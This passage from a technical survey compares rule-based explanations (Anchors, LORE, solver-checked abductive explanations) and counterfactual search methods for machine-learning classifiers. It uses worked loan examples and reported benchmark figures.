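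Two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same person. With tabular data this can happen only rarely, because everyone covered by both rules is an exception to one of them. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95, the overlap can't exceed 5% of the sum of their coverages. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user to such a conflict and perhaps raising the precision threshold.

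Short anchors with wide coverage can reveal that a model is taking a shortcut. One system that answers questions about photographs correctly replied "dog" when asked what animal a picture showed. The anchor for that answer was the word "What", and the system also replied "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured. In the 2016 paper, the word "many" was enough to make a similar system answer "2", whether the question was about people, zebras or planes.

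### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well a user could predict a model's output on new cases from a single explanation. They trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees and a small neural network on each of three datasets, which covered census incomes, rearrests of released prisoners, and loans from Lending Club. A simulated user read one explanation and then predicted the model's output on every test case to which the explanation seemed to apply.

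For an anchor, those are the cases that satisfy the rule. LIME has no such limit, so they simulated a naive LIME user, who applied the weights to every case, and a tuned one, who predicted only when the surrogate was confident enough. They set the confidence cut-off so that the tuned user's average precision matched that of the anchors. The table gives percentages.

| Data and model | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, tuned LIME |
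|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Census, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Census, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
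| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors were right on 93% to 100% of the cases they covered, and naive LIME on 66% to 81% of all cases. The naive user is a weak opponent, since nobody designed LIME's weights for cases far from the instance. Tuned LIME had the higher coverage in five of the nine comparisons. Its cut-offs ranged from 67% to 91%, however, and Ribeiro and colleagues found them by looking at the test data, which a real user couldn't do. The main advantage of an anchor is therefore that its limits are visible. (The paper also reports a study with 26 people.)

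A rule precise enough to be an anchor may cover few cases. A typical anchor for the neural network on the rearrest data applied to about one person in 90. A reader can learn more from a set of anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues pick the set greedily to cover as many people as possible, as SP-LIME does for features. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten anchors chosen this way covered about half of the test cases, compared with 4.8% for an average single anchor. In the 2016 paper, two rules covered 65% of the census data and 81% of a set of hospital readmissions, so those complex models behaved simply over most of their inputs.

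### Rules from a local decision tree

LORE is a rival method that doesn't need fixed ranges. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fit a small decision tree near the instance and read the rule from it:

1. Make 500 copies of the instance and evolve them for ten generations with a genetic algorithm, which swaps values between copies and changes some at random. It favours copies that are close to the instance, but not identical to it, and get the same decision.
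2. Do the same with another 500, favouring close copies that get a different decision.
3. Train a decision tree on the resulting 1,000 copies, with the black box's decisions as labels.
4. Follow the instance down the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule.
5. Find the paths that lead to the other decision, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the instance fails. They become counterfactual rules.

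The two groups of copies lie close to the decision boundary on either side, so the tree can place its splits close to the real thresholds. If it finds the lender's thresholds exactly, A's rule is "income below 50" and the counterfactual rule is "income at least 50 and debt at most 20", where A fails only the income condition.

On census, credit and criminal-justice data, LORE's rules had about the same precision as anchors and consistently better coverage. Guidotti and colleagues also explained each instance ten times and measured how closely the rules agreed on which features to use, where 1 is complete agreement. LORE was more consistent than Anchors on every dataset and model. For one type of model on German credit data, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors scored 0.32.

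LORE's rules describe the tree, though, and LORE doesn't test them against the black box to a set level of confidence as Anchors does. This weakness is clearest in the counterfactuals. When Guidotti and colleagues changed instances just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule, the tree and the black box agreed on only 59% of the changed instances, compared with 96% of the originals.

Bodria and colleagues later ran Anchors and LORE on the same records. For three models trained on the German credit data, Anchors had a fidelity between 0.62 and 0.80, while LORE's was about 0.98. They mention a minimum precision of 0.40 when describing their timing tests. If they also used that setting for Anchors here, it would explain much of the gap. On census data, both methods scored about 0.98 or higher for the two tree-based models.

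LORE was less stable than Anchors this time. On the credit data, its explanations changed about six times as much between similar inputs. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Guidotti and colleagues repeated the explanation of one unchanged instance, while Bodria and colleagues compared neighbouring ones. LORE trains a new tree for each person, so the splits can be quite different for two very similar people, whereas Anchors uses the same ranges for both. LORE was also slower on census data, taking 15 to 50 seconds per explanation, compared with 2 to 5 for Anchors.

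### Rules for numerical predictions

Anchors needs to classify a prediction as changed or unchanged when the input is altered, but almost any alteration slightly changes a numerical prediction, such as a house price. Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, count a numerical prediction as unchanged if it stays within a set interval around the original. They look for the smallest set of features whose values keep it there with a probability of at least 0.9, and widen those values into the largest ranges that still meet this threshold. One such rule, for a forest that predicted hourly bicycle hire in Washington, was that demand is 20 bicycles between 5:30 and 6:30 on a working day. The rule's average error over the 134 hours it covered was 12 bicycles.

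Their rules must also have high precision at every point in their range, whereas an anchor needs it only on average over its range. Suppose the threshold for A were 0.7. "Income 40–60" would pass as an anchor with its average of 0.75, even though the model refuses everyone in the lower half of that range and only half of those in the upper half. The stricter definition excludes incomes of 50 and above but can extend down to 20, which gives "income below 50".

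Amoukou and Brunel compared their method with Anchors on three datasets, using random forests as the black boxes. Their rules were at least as accurate on unseen cases and had coverage of 0.30, 0.41 and 0.76, against 0.23, 0.31 and 0.74 for Anchors. On health-survey data, 704 of 991 anchors had a single condition, but the longest had 16, compared with seven for the longest of their own rules.

The instability they report is more worrying. They explained the prediction for each of 100 people from the COMPAS data 50 times, adding noise too slight to change the prediction, and Anchors produced an average of ten different rules per person. Without any noise, it still produced seven. The tolerance ε probably contributes, because it lets KL-LUCB return any of several candidates whose precisions are within 0.1 of one another. Their own method averaged 1.5 rules under the same noise, but the comparison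 favored it because it estimates its probabilities with a random forest and the models being explained were also random forests.

### Reusing earlier rules

Anchors needs many queries, and the time they take depends on the model. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 0.18 seconds per explanation for boosted trees on census data, but 513 seconds when Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified the sentiment of film reviews. Every query through a paid interface would also cost money.

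MAnchors saves queries by reusing earlier rules instead of always starting from the empty rule. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an intermediate rule with a precision of about 0.8, which is still general enough to be useful for other inputs. For a new input, MAnchors finds a similar input in its memory and replaces each condition of the stored rule with the nearest equivalent. For example, "best" in an earlier review's rule may become "nice" in the new one. The ordinary search then continues from the adapted rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches 0.95.

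This reduced the average time for Llama 3 from 513 to 59 seconds, a speed-up of 8.74 times, with 87% fewer copies. For Gemma 2, a smaller language model, the speed-up was 4.56 times on one set of texts and 2.91 times on another. For the other models, which included random forests and an image classifier, it was between 1.69 and 2.11 times.

The rules get slightly worse. With Llama 3, the average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and the coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, because an adapted condition sometimes doesn't suit the new input and the search must add others. Yu and colleagues also set δ to 0.6, which by the definition of an anchor requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches the threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper. The time saved also depends on having explained similar inputs before, so the method would help a lender that explains thousands of refusals but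 not an applicant with a single refusal to explain.

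## How far an anchor's precision guarantee reaches

Precision is estimated from a sample, so an anchor's precision is at least τ only with probability at least 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues call this guarantee "probably approximately correct". It covers only copies drawn from the perturbation distribution, and the model may behave quite differently on inputs drawn another way.

Suppose 96% of the lender's past applicants owed at most 20. To explain applicant B's approval, Anchors tests rules on copies of B whose debts are drawn from these past applicants. The rule "income 50–60" then has a precision of 0.96 and passes the 0.95 threshold without any condition on debt. Yet the model refuses everyone who earns 55 and owes 30. If the lender expands into a region where half the applicants owe more than 20, the rule's precision falls to 0.5 there, although the model hasn't changed.

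Precision is also an average, so the exceptions can all be in one group. In this example they are the applicants who owe more than 20, for whom the rule is always wrong. The risk δ applies to each explanation separately, so a lender that explains 1,000 decisions with δ at 0.05 could end up with about 50 rules whose precision is below the threshold.

### Explanations that a solver can prove

An abductive explanation has no exceptions. It is a set S of the instance's features whose values fix the prediction over the whole input space. For an instance v and every possible input x,

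if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

The set S must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from it makes the statement false. Applicant A's abductive explanation is an income of 44, because the model refuses everyone with that income. Applicant B's explanation needs both the income of 56 and the debt of 12.

Finding such a set takes a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a list of logical conditions or proves that none exists. The procedure is short:

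1. Fix all the instance's feature values.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver for an input that has the remaining fixed values but gets a different prediction.
4. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features.

One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more of them only adds inputs to check, so a feature that is necessary at one step stays necessary later. However, the solver needs the model written out as a formula, so the procedure doesn't work on a black box.

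*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) demonstrates how a solver finds an explanation, using a toy model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree that tests one yes-or-no feature and returns a score, and the class with the highest score wins. A bear gives milk, so "mammal" scores 0.3615. No other class can score more than 0.2853, which "bird" gets if the animal has feathers. The solver can therefore let every feature except milk vary without changing the prediction. If milk could vary too, an animal with feathers and no milk would be classified as a bird, so the whole explanation is "gives milk".

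The same model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explained this prediction with the rule that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the seven trees splits on hair or teeth, so the model does not use half of the features in the rule.

The solver's explanation for the viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. Replacing the tail with venom gives another valid explanation. A prediction can have many abductive explanations, and the order in which the solver tries the features determines which one it finds.

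### Rules with exceptions

Checking a rule is easier than finding one, since a single solver call either proves the rule or finds an exception. Ignatiev and colleagues checked explanations of boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class. LIME doesn't return rules, so they treated its top features as a rule. They had LIME return as many features as there were in an explanation the solver had already found.

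| Data | LIME explanations with an exception | Anchors with an exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors did well only on the Lending Club data, where one condition was usually enough to determine the prediction. On the other datasets, its rules were much shorter than the provable rules. LIME had fewer exceptions than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but its setup included help with the number of features, and its weights were not meant as sufficient conditions.

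A rule counts as having an exception if the solver finds a single one anywhere in the input space, so these percentages are not error rates. If a rule leaves ten features free and each has four possible values, there are over a million combinations, and a rule that holds for 99.9% of them still has about a thousand exceptions. The results show that most anchors are not strict guarantees. But because Anchors explicitly allows some exceptions, the results can't show whether the rules fall short of the precision it reports.

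On four datasets, the solver checked and repaired rules about as quickly as LIME and Anchors produced explanations, but it was slower on German credit. LIME averaged 0.28 to 0.64 seconds per explanation and Anchors averaged 0.10 to 0.39. The solver took at most 0.17 seconds to check a rule on those four datasets and 1.33 seconds on German credit. It repaired a faulty rule in under half a second on the four and in 8.26 seconds on German credit, where finding the shortest possible explanation took 63 seconds.

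### Counting the exceptions

To measure how often a rule fails, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, count the inputs instead of searching for one exception. They write the model, the rule and the set of allowed inputs as one logical formula. The rule's true precision is then

(number of allowed inputs that satisfy the rule and keep the prediction) / (number of allowed inputs that satisfy the rule).

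They applied this to binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals can only be −1 or 1, which makes them easier to express in logic. Exact counting was infeasible even with only about 25 neurons per layer, so they used an approximate counter. Its formal guarantee allows a count to be wrong by a factor of 1.8, but its typical error in earlier tests was only about 4%.

Anchors reported its precision fairly accurately on some datasets and rather inaccurately on others. In *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, Iser (2024) summarises the study as showing that Anchors gives unrealistically high estimates.

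Part of such a gap can come from a difference in distributions. Counting gives every allowed input the same weight, whereas Anchors, for tabular data, draws the values a rule leaves free from real rows. In the example of the lender whose past applicants mostly owed little, "income 50–60" would have a precision of 0.96 under the distribution Anchors samples from. It would have a precision of 0.5 under the equal weights used in counting, because half of the possible debts are above 20.

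*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) addressed this by also running Anchors on copies drawn evenly from the input space. Anchors failed to give precise and short explanations with either kind of copy, so the difference in distributions is not the only problem. Its rules also often included features that the tree had not tested on its way to the prediction, which are unnecessary because the tests along that path already determine the answer.

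### Inputs that cannot occur

A defender of Anchors can object that we shouldn't search the full input space for exceptions to a rule, because it includes impossible cases, such as unmarried husbands and people whose monthly and yearly incomes contradict each other. A rule that fails only on such cases never misleads anyone about a real one.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested this objection in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They used a solver to extract if-then rules that hold without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". On average, each of these background rules held for over 99% of unseen records. They then repeated the check of LIME, SHAP and Anchors on 62 versions of 24 datasets, ignoring any exception that broke a background rule. The table gives the percentage of explanations without an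 exception for decision lists (ordered lists of if-then rules), boosted trees and binarized networks.

| Method | Lists, all inputs | Lists, with background rules | Trees, all inputs | Trees, with background rules | Networks, all inputs | Networks, with background rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 | 31.1 | 38.3 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 | 91.7 | 72.9 | 93.8 | 58.9 | 95.0 |
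| Anchors | 24.0 | 73.9 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 6.6 | 70.1 |

The objection is largely right. About two-thirds of the anchors that failed on the full input space had no exception left once the background rules applied. But 26% to 30% of all anchors still failed. The extracted rules can't rule out every impossible input, so some of the remaining exceptions may be impossible too. A few of the rules, however, exclude inputs that do occur in the unseen records.

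For LIME and SHAP, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues used every feature whose weight favoured the prediction. A long list of conditions is more likely to be sufficient, so SHAP's high scores don't make it the better source of rules. The great majority of the correct explanations from all three methods contained conditions that the solver could remove.

Results on images also suggest that impossible inputs are not the only reason anchors fall short of their precision threshold. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) used Anchors, with a threshold of 0.95, to explain a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. It then measured each rule's precision on images drawn from a statistical model of the handwriting data, which are more realistic than arbitrary combinations of pixels. Precision was still much lower than 0.95.

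Background rules also shorten abductive explanations. For binarized networks trained on census data, the average length of the shortest explanation fell from 7.5 conditions to 3.0. The shorter explanations are easier to read, but they depend on facts about the data as well as the model. If the loan table included monthly income, a background rule linking it to yearly income would make A's monthly income alone a valid explanation of the refusal, although the model doesn't use it. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues therefore also report which background rules each explanation relies on, so that a person can reject an explanation that relies on a doubtful rule.

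The solver was faster than Anchors on all three kinds of model. With background rules, it took 82 milliseconds per explanation for boosted trees, compared with 351 for Anchors, and 152 milliseconds for binarized networks, compared with 11,384. But these models were small, with 25 trees per class or a few dozen neurons per layer.

A solver can be used on a black box indirectly, through a surrogate model. Iser describes Asteryx, a method that fits a random forest to samples of the black box's behaviour and computes exact explanations of the forest. The proof applies only to the forest, which may disagree with the black box.

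### Allowing some exceptions

Probabilistic abductive explanations relax the requirement of certainty. Each is a minimal set of features for which at least a share T, such as 0.95, of the inputs with the same values for those features get the same prediction. This is close to the definition of an anchor, but the share is calculated from the model's formula instead of estimated from a sample of its outputs. The usual definition of these explanations counts every combination of feature values equally, so impossible inputs still affect the share.

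Allowing exceptions makes the problem much harder. Fixing more features never makes an ordinary abductive explanation insufficient, but it can make a probabilistic one insufficient. For example, fixing A's debt lowers the precision from 0.69 to 0.375, so with T at 0.65, the empty set is sufficient to explain A's refusal but the set containing only A's debt is not. An algorithm that frees one feature at a time can therefore miss a smaller explanation, and only checking every subset is certain to find it.

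*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem of computing these explanations as probably beyond the reach of automated solvers. For models written as logical circuits, it belongs to a class of problems that involve searching many candidates and solving a hard counting problem for each. The problem is easier for some simpler models. For a decision tree, a locally minimal explanation, meaning one from which no single feature can be dropped, can be found in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

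*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that a locally minimal explanation isn't always the shortest. In its example, a tree uses three features and T is 0.7. The third feature alone keeps the prediction on exactly 70% of inputs, so it is a sufficient explanation. But an algorithm that tries to drop the third feature first will succeed, because the other two together keep the prediction on 75%. It then can't drop either of those, because alone they keep the prediction on only 60% and 56%, so it returns two features instead of one. In practice, locally minimal explanations seem rarely to contain a smaller sufficient set. In earlier experiments on decision trees, 99.8% of them didn't. They still may not have been the shortest possible, since the two-feature explanation in the example doesn't contain a smaller sufficient set either.

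The approach extends to random forests and binarized networks by estimating the share T through approximate counting or sampling. For the networks, the explanations were one-third to two-thirds shorter than ordinary abductive ones. The resulting explanations are nearly as short as anchors, but the estimate of their precision again carries some error.

### What Anchors selects in a text

We can also learn how reliable Anchors is by applying it to models so simple that we know which words matter. Lopardo and colleagues did this mathematically for text, using the released code's default of replacing words with "UNK". They found that the code looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, whereas the 2018 definition requires the one with the highest coverage. The code uses length as a stand-in because computing coverage requires a collection of documents, which the user may not have.

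The proofs concern an idealised version of Anchors that examines every possible rule. It finds the shortest rules that reach the precision threshold, then picks the most precise of them. For five kinds of model, its anchors and those from the released code shared 87% to 100% of their words on restaurant reviews, and 68% to 100% on longer Yelp reviews.

The idealised version of Anchors never includes a word that doesn't affect the model's prediction, since removing that word would shorten the rule without lowering its precision. The released code sometimes includes such words. In a test on a linear model that gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero, the word still appeared in four anchors over 100 runs, and a reader of those anchors would wrongly conclude that it mattered. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the approximate search causes these errors.

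Anchors can also omit a word that the model requires. Suppose a model calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". To test the rule "good", the released code replaces each occurrence of "very" independently with probability 1/2. If "very" occurs m times, at least one occurrence survives with probability 1 − 1/2^m, which is also the precision of the rule:

- With four occurrences, the precision is 0.9375. This is below 0.95, so the anchor needs both words.
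- With five, the precision is 0.969, and "good" alone is enough.

In 100 runs on each version of a review, the released code mostly behaved as predicted, and adding a fifth "very" to the review usually removed the word from the anchor. The anchor "good" is precise for altered copies of that review, but it fails on every new review that contains "good" but not "very".

An anchor can also leave out a second, independent reason for the prediction. A model might classify a review as positive if it contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the idealised version of Anchors always selects "good" because that rule is shorter. The explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the review would have stayed positive without "good".

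For linear classifiers based on TF-IDF, Anchors adds words in order of their coefficient multiplied by their inverse document frequency, which is higher for words that occur in fewer documents. In a collection of 999 reviews, a word found in 9 of them has an inverse document frequency of 5.6, and one found in 499 has 1.7. If their coefficients are equal, Anchors adds the rarer word first. The number of times a word occurs in the review being explained doesn't affect this order, but it does increase the word's LIME weight.

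The proof relies on an approximation of precision, and the bound on its error shrinks as documents get longer. For a text with d different words, the bound is at best 7.15/√d. It exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, for texts with fewer than about 50 different words, which include most of the restaurant reviews. In simulations, though, the approximation was good even for short texts.

Lopardo and colleagues compared the released code's anchors with the words that this ranking would put first. For logistic regression, the overlap (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.69 on restaurant reviews, 0.35 on Yelp and 0.32 on film reviews. The overlap rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 when they included only predictions made with less than 75% confidence. If a model is very confident, many different short rules keep the prediction unchanged, and the code returns any one of them. In that case, a word's absence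 from the anchor is weak evidence that the model didn't rely on it.

Lopardo and colleagues got similar results for neural networks when they used the model's gradient in place of the coefficients. With a ten-layer network, the overlap was 0.76 on restaurant reviews and 0.55 on film reviews. On a sample of 50 restaurant reviews, filling the gaps with BERT instead of "UNK" gave an overlap of 0.83 for a three-layer network, but took ten times as long and produced longer anchors.

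## How the nearest counterfactual is found

The lender's written rule shows that Applicant A, who earns 44 and owes 12, would have got the loan with an income of 50. A counterfactual search usually has to find such a point without access to the rule, and it needs a definition of distance to determine which point is nearest.

### The objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that minimises

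λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the instance, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term grows as the model's output departs from the target, and the second grows as x′ moves away from the instance. The number λ sets how much the target counts. If λ is too small, staying near the instance is cheaper than reaching the target. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem, raise λ and solve it again, until the output is close enough to y′.

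For example, suppose a lender's model returns a score of 0.01 × income, and A needs a score of 0.5. If the distance is the change in income divided by 20, the best x′ for each λ is:

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 47.5 | 0.475 |
| 1,000 | 49.75 | 0.4975 |
| 10,000 | 49.975 | 0.49975 |

Once λ is above about 42, the score falls short of the target by 2.5/λ. The shortfall never reaches zero, so the user has to decide how much is acceptable.

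Wachter and colleagues use Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, which lowers the objective step by step by following its gradient. In training, Adam adjusts the model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and it adjusts the input. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

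A lender can compute the gradient from its own model and send the applicant only the counterfactual, without giving access to the model. An outsider who receives scores can estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly. Neither approach works on the yes-or-no loan model, because its output is flat except at the boundary. The only gradient comes from the distance term, which pulls x′ back towards A however large λ is. An income of 50 still minimises the objective once λ exceeds 0.3, but finding it requires a method that doesn't rely on gradients. Decision trees and random forests cause the same problem because they are also step functions.

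### How distance decides the answer

Wachter and colleagues tested several distances on the network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction, a score of 0. They first used the squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared changes. The data record white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the search returned meaningless race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. They then ran each search twice, with race fixed at 0 and at 1, and kept the closer result. The table gives each student's grade average and exam score, then those of the counterfactuals.

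| Predicted score | Student | Euclidean | Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | L1, scaled by median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

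Nobody has a grade average of −1.6 or 8.4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, but the plain distance treats a one-point change in either the same. Changing the grade average is therefore the shortest way to change the prediction. Scaling by the standard deviation corrects for this, and the search then changes mainly the exam score. With the distance in the last column, it doesn't change the grade average at all.

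The third and fourth students are black, and all their counterfactuals in the table change their race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that a prediction is independent of race. The three white students' counterfactuals leave race unchanged, even though the same network predicts their grades.

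The last column uses the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The sum runs over the features. Adding up absolute changes gives the L1, or Manhattan, distance. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. In the loan data, the median income is 60 and half the applicants are within 20 of it, so the MAD of income is 20. The MAD of debt is 10. A few enormous incomes would greatly increase the standard deviation but hardly change the MAD.

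A's nearest approval, at an income of 50, is therefore 6/20 = 0.3 away. Applicant C has the same income as A but a debt of 25, and needs to earn 6 more and owe 5 less, so C's nearest approval is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 away.

The approved applicants fill a rectangle, so a refused applicant's nearest approval is the same however we scale the two features. An approved applicant's nearest refusal does depend on the scaling. For an approved applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12, the nearest refusal without scaling is at a debt just over 20, because debt has to rise by only 8 but income would have to fall by 10. With scaling, the change in debt is 0.8 and the change in income is 0.5, so the nearest refusal is at an income just under 50.

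The L1 distance also tends to produce sparse counterfactuals, which change only a few features. Suppose a score has to rise by 2 points, and that one MAD of extra income adds 2 points while one MAD less debt adds 1. Under the L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual changes income alone, at a distance of 1. Under the squared Euclidean distance, the nearest one raises income by 0.8 MAD and lowers debt by 0.4 MAD, at a distance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, compared with 1 for changing income alone. Small changes add very little to the distance once squared, so the search spreads the change over both features. Wachter and colleagues also used the L1 distance to explain a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight measurements, and their three examples each changed only one or two of them.

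The MAD can't scale a column in which more than half the values are the same, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. This happens with capital gains, which most people don't have, and with any yes-or-no column in which one answer is more common. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, give categories a simpler distance of 1 if the category changes and 0 if it doesn't. They note that a distance based on how common each category is wouldn't show how hard the category is to change. For example, earning a new degree takes years regardless of how many people have one.

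*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) divides each numerical change by the feature's range and compares three ways of combining the changes into a distance. For a random forest's predictions on census data, the nearest counterfactual required a different age in 13.2% of cases when the distance was the number of changed features, in 20.4% with L1, and in 84.4% when the distance was the largest single change. If only the largest change counts, changing age by a smaller amount doesn't increase the distance.

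No scaling measures how hard a change would be for the person who has to make it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are rarely directly comparable, because their numerical scales don't map meaningfully onto one another. For A, earning 6 more and owing 3 less are both a distance of 0.3, but one may be much harder than the other. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists other distances in use, including edit distances and the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. If two features normally rise together, as height and weight do, the Mahalanobis distance is smaller for raising both than for raising one and lowering the other.

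### Searching with queries alone

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed a search called Growing Spheres for someone who can query a model but has no data except the instance. The model only needs to return a class. With all features scaled to the same range, the search has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random points from a small ball around the instance and query the model on them.
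2. If any point gets a different class, halve the ball's radius and draw again. Repeat until every point gets the instance's class.
3. Draw further batches from thin shells around the ball, moving outwards until a point gets a different class.
4. Take the nearest such point and restore its features to the instance's values one at a time, smallest change first. Stop just before the class changes back.

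Step 2 matters because a ball that is too large could already extend past the nearest part of the boundary. Step 4 makes the counterfactual sparser.

If we scale income and debt from 0 to 1, A is 0.075 from the boundary. In one experiment, Laugel and colleagues used batches of 10,000 points and a radius of 0.001. With these settings, the search would need about 75 batches for A, or 750,000 queries. It would find a point with an income slightly above 50 and a slightly different debt, then restore the debt to 12. Thicker shells would need far fewer queries but would locate the boundary less precisely.

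Step 4 can also stop too early. Suppose the search has found an approval at an income of 51 and a debt of 7. On the scaled features, income has changed by 0.0875 and debt by 0.125, so the search first tests restoring income to its original value. That changes the prediction to a refusal, so the search stops and keeps the change in debt, even though it was unnecessary.

A counterfactual may change only a few features even when the model uses many. Laugel and colleagues explained a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether people will share a news article more than 1,400 times. For one article the forest predicted would be unpopular, the counterfactual changed only two features, both measuring how widely people had shared related articles.

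Finding a point across the boundary by random search gets harder as the number of features grows. Suppose the boundary is flat and only one feature has to change. At a radius 10% greater than the distance to the boundary, about one random point in 7 is across it when there are two features, but only about one in 170 million when there are 20. A random step spreads over all 20 features, so it rarely goes far enough in the one that has to change.

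The shells must therefore grow well past the boundary before a sample crosses it. With 784 features, one for each pixel in a small picture of a digit, and 10,000 points per shell, the search would first find a counterfactual at roughly six or seven times the true distance. Restoring the features that didn't need to change removes most of this excess distance if the boundary depends on a single feature, but much less if it depends on many.

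Bisection locates a boundary point with very few queries if a point on the other side is already known. Suppose A is compared with a past applicant whom the model approved, with an income of 76 and a debt of 8. The search queries the midpoint between the two and then keeps halving the part of the line that contains the boundary:

| Query | Income | Debt | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | approve |
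| 2 | 52 | 11 | approve |
| 3 | 48 | 11.5 | refuse |
| 4 | 50 | 11.25 | approve |

Ten queries narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the line's length, but a boundary point elsewhere may be closer to A.

In *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, Sin and Toutounchian (2025) bisect between random pairs of data points with opposite predictions to find points on the decision boundary. They often use tens of thousands of pairs, and return the boundary point closest to the instance. They can reuse the boundary points for later instances. They also tried querying a regular grid of points, but a grid with ten values for each of ten features has 10 billion points, and their computer ran out of memory.

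Sin and Toutounchian compared bisection with three query-only searches from DiCE, a software package by Mothilal and colleagues. One picks the nearest training examples with the desired outcome, and another changes features at random. The third is a genetic search like LORE's, which favours candidates that are close to the instance and change few features. For a logistic regression with 20 features, the average distance from the instance to its counterfactuals was 5.4 with bisection and between 10.2 and 11.0 with the DiCE searches. The comparison is biased towards bisection, because Sin and Toutounchian set the DiCE searches to return five counterfactuals per instance instead of only the nearest.

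Bisection did worse against a gradient search on Wachter and colleagues' objective. On a neural network with two features, the distances were almost equal, at 1.53 for bisection and 1.51 for the gradient search. On one with 20 features, they were 2.20 and 0.89. Sin and Toutounchian attribute bisection's larger distances to gaps between their boundary points, which can miss the closest part of the boundary.

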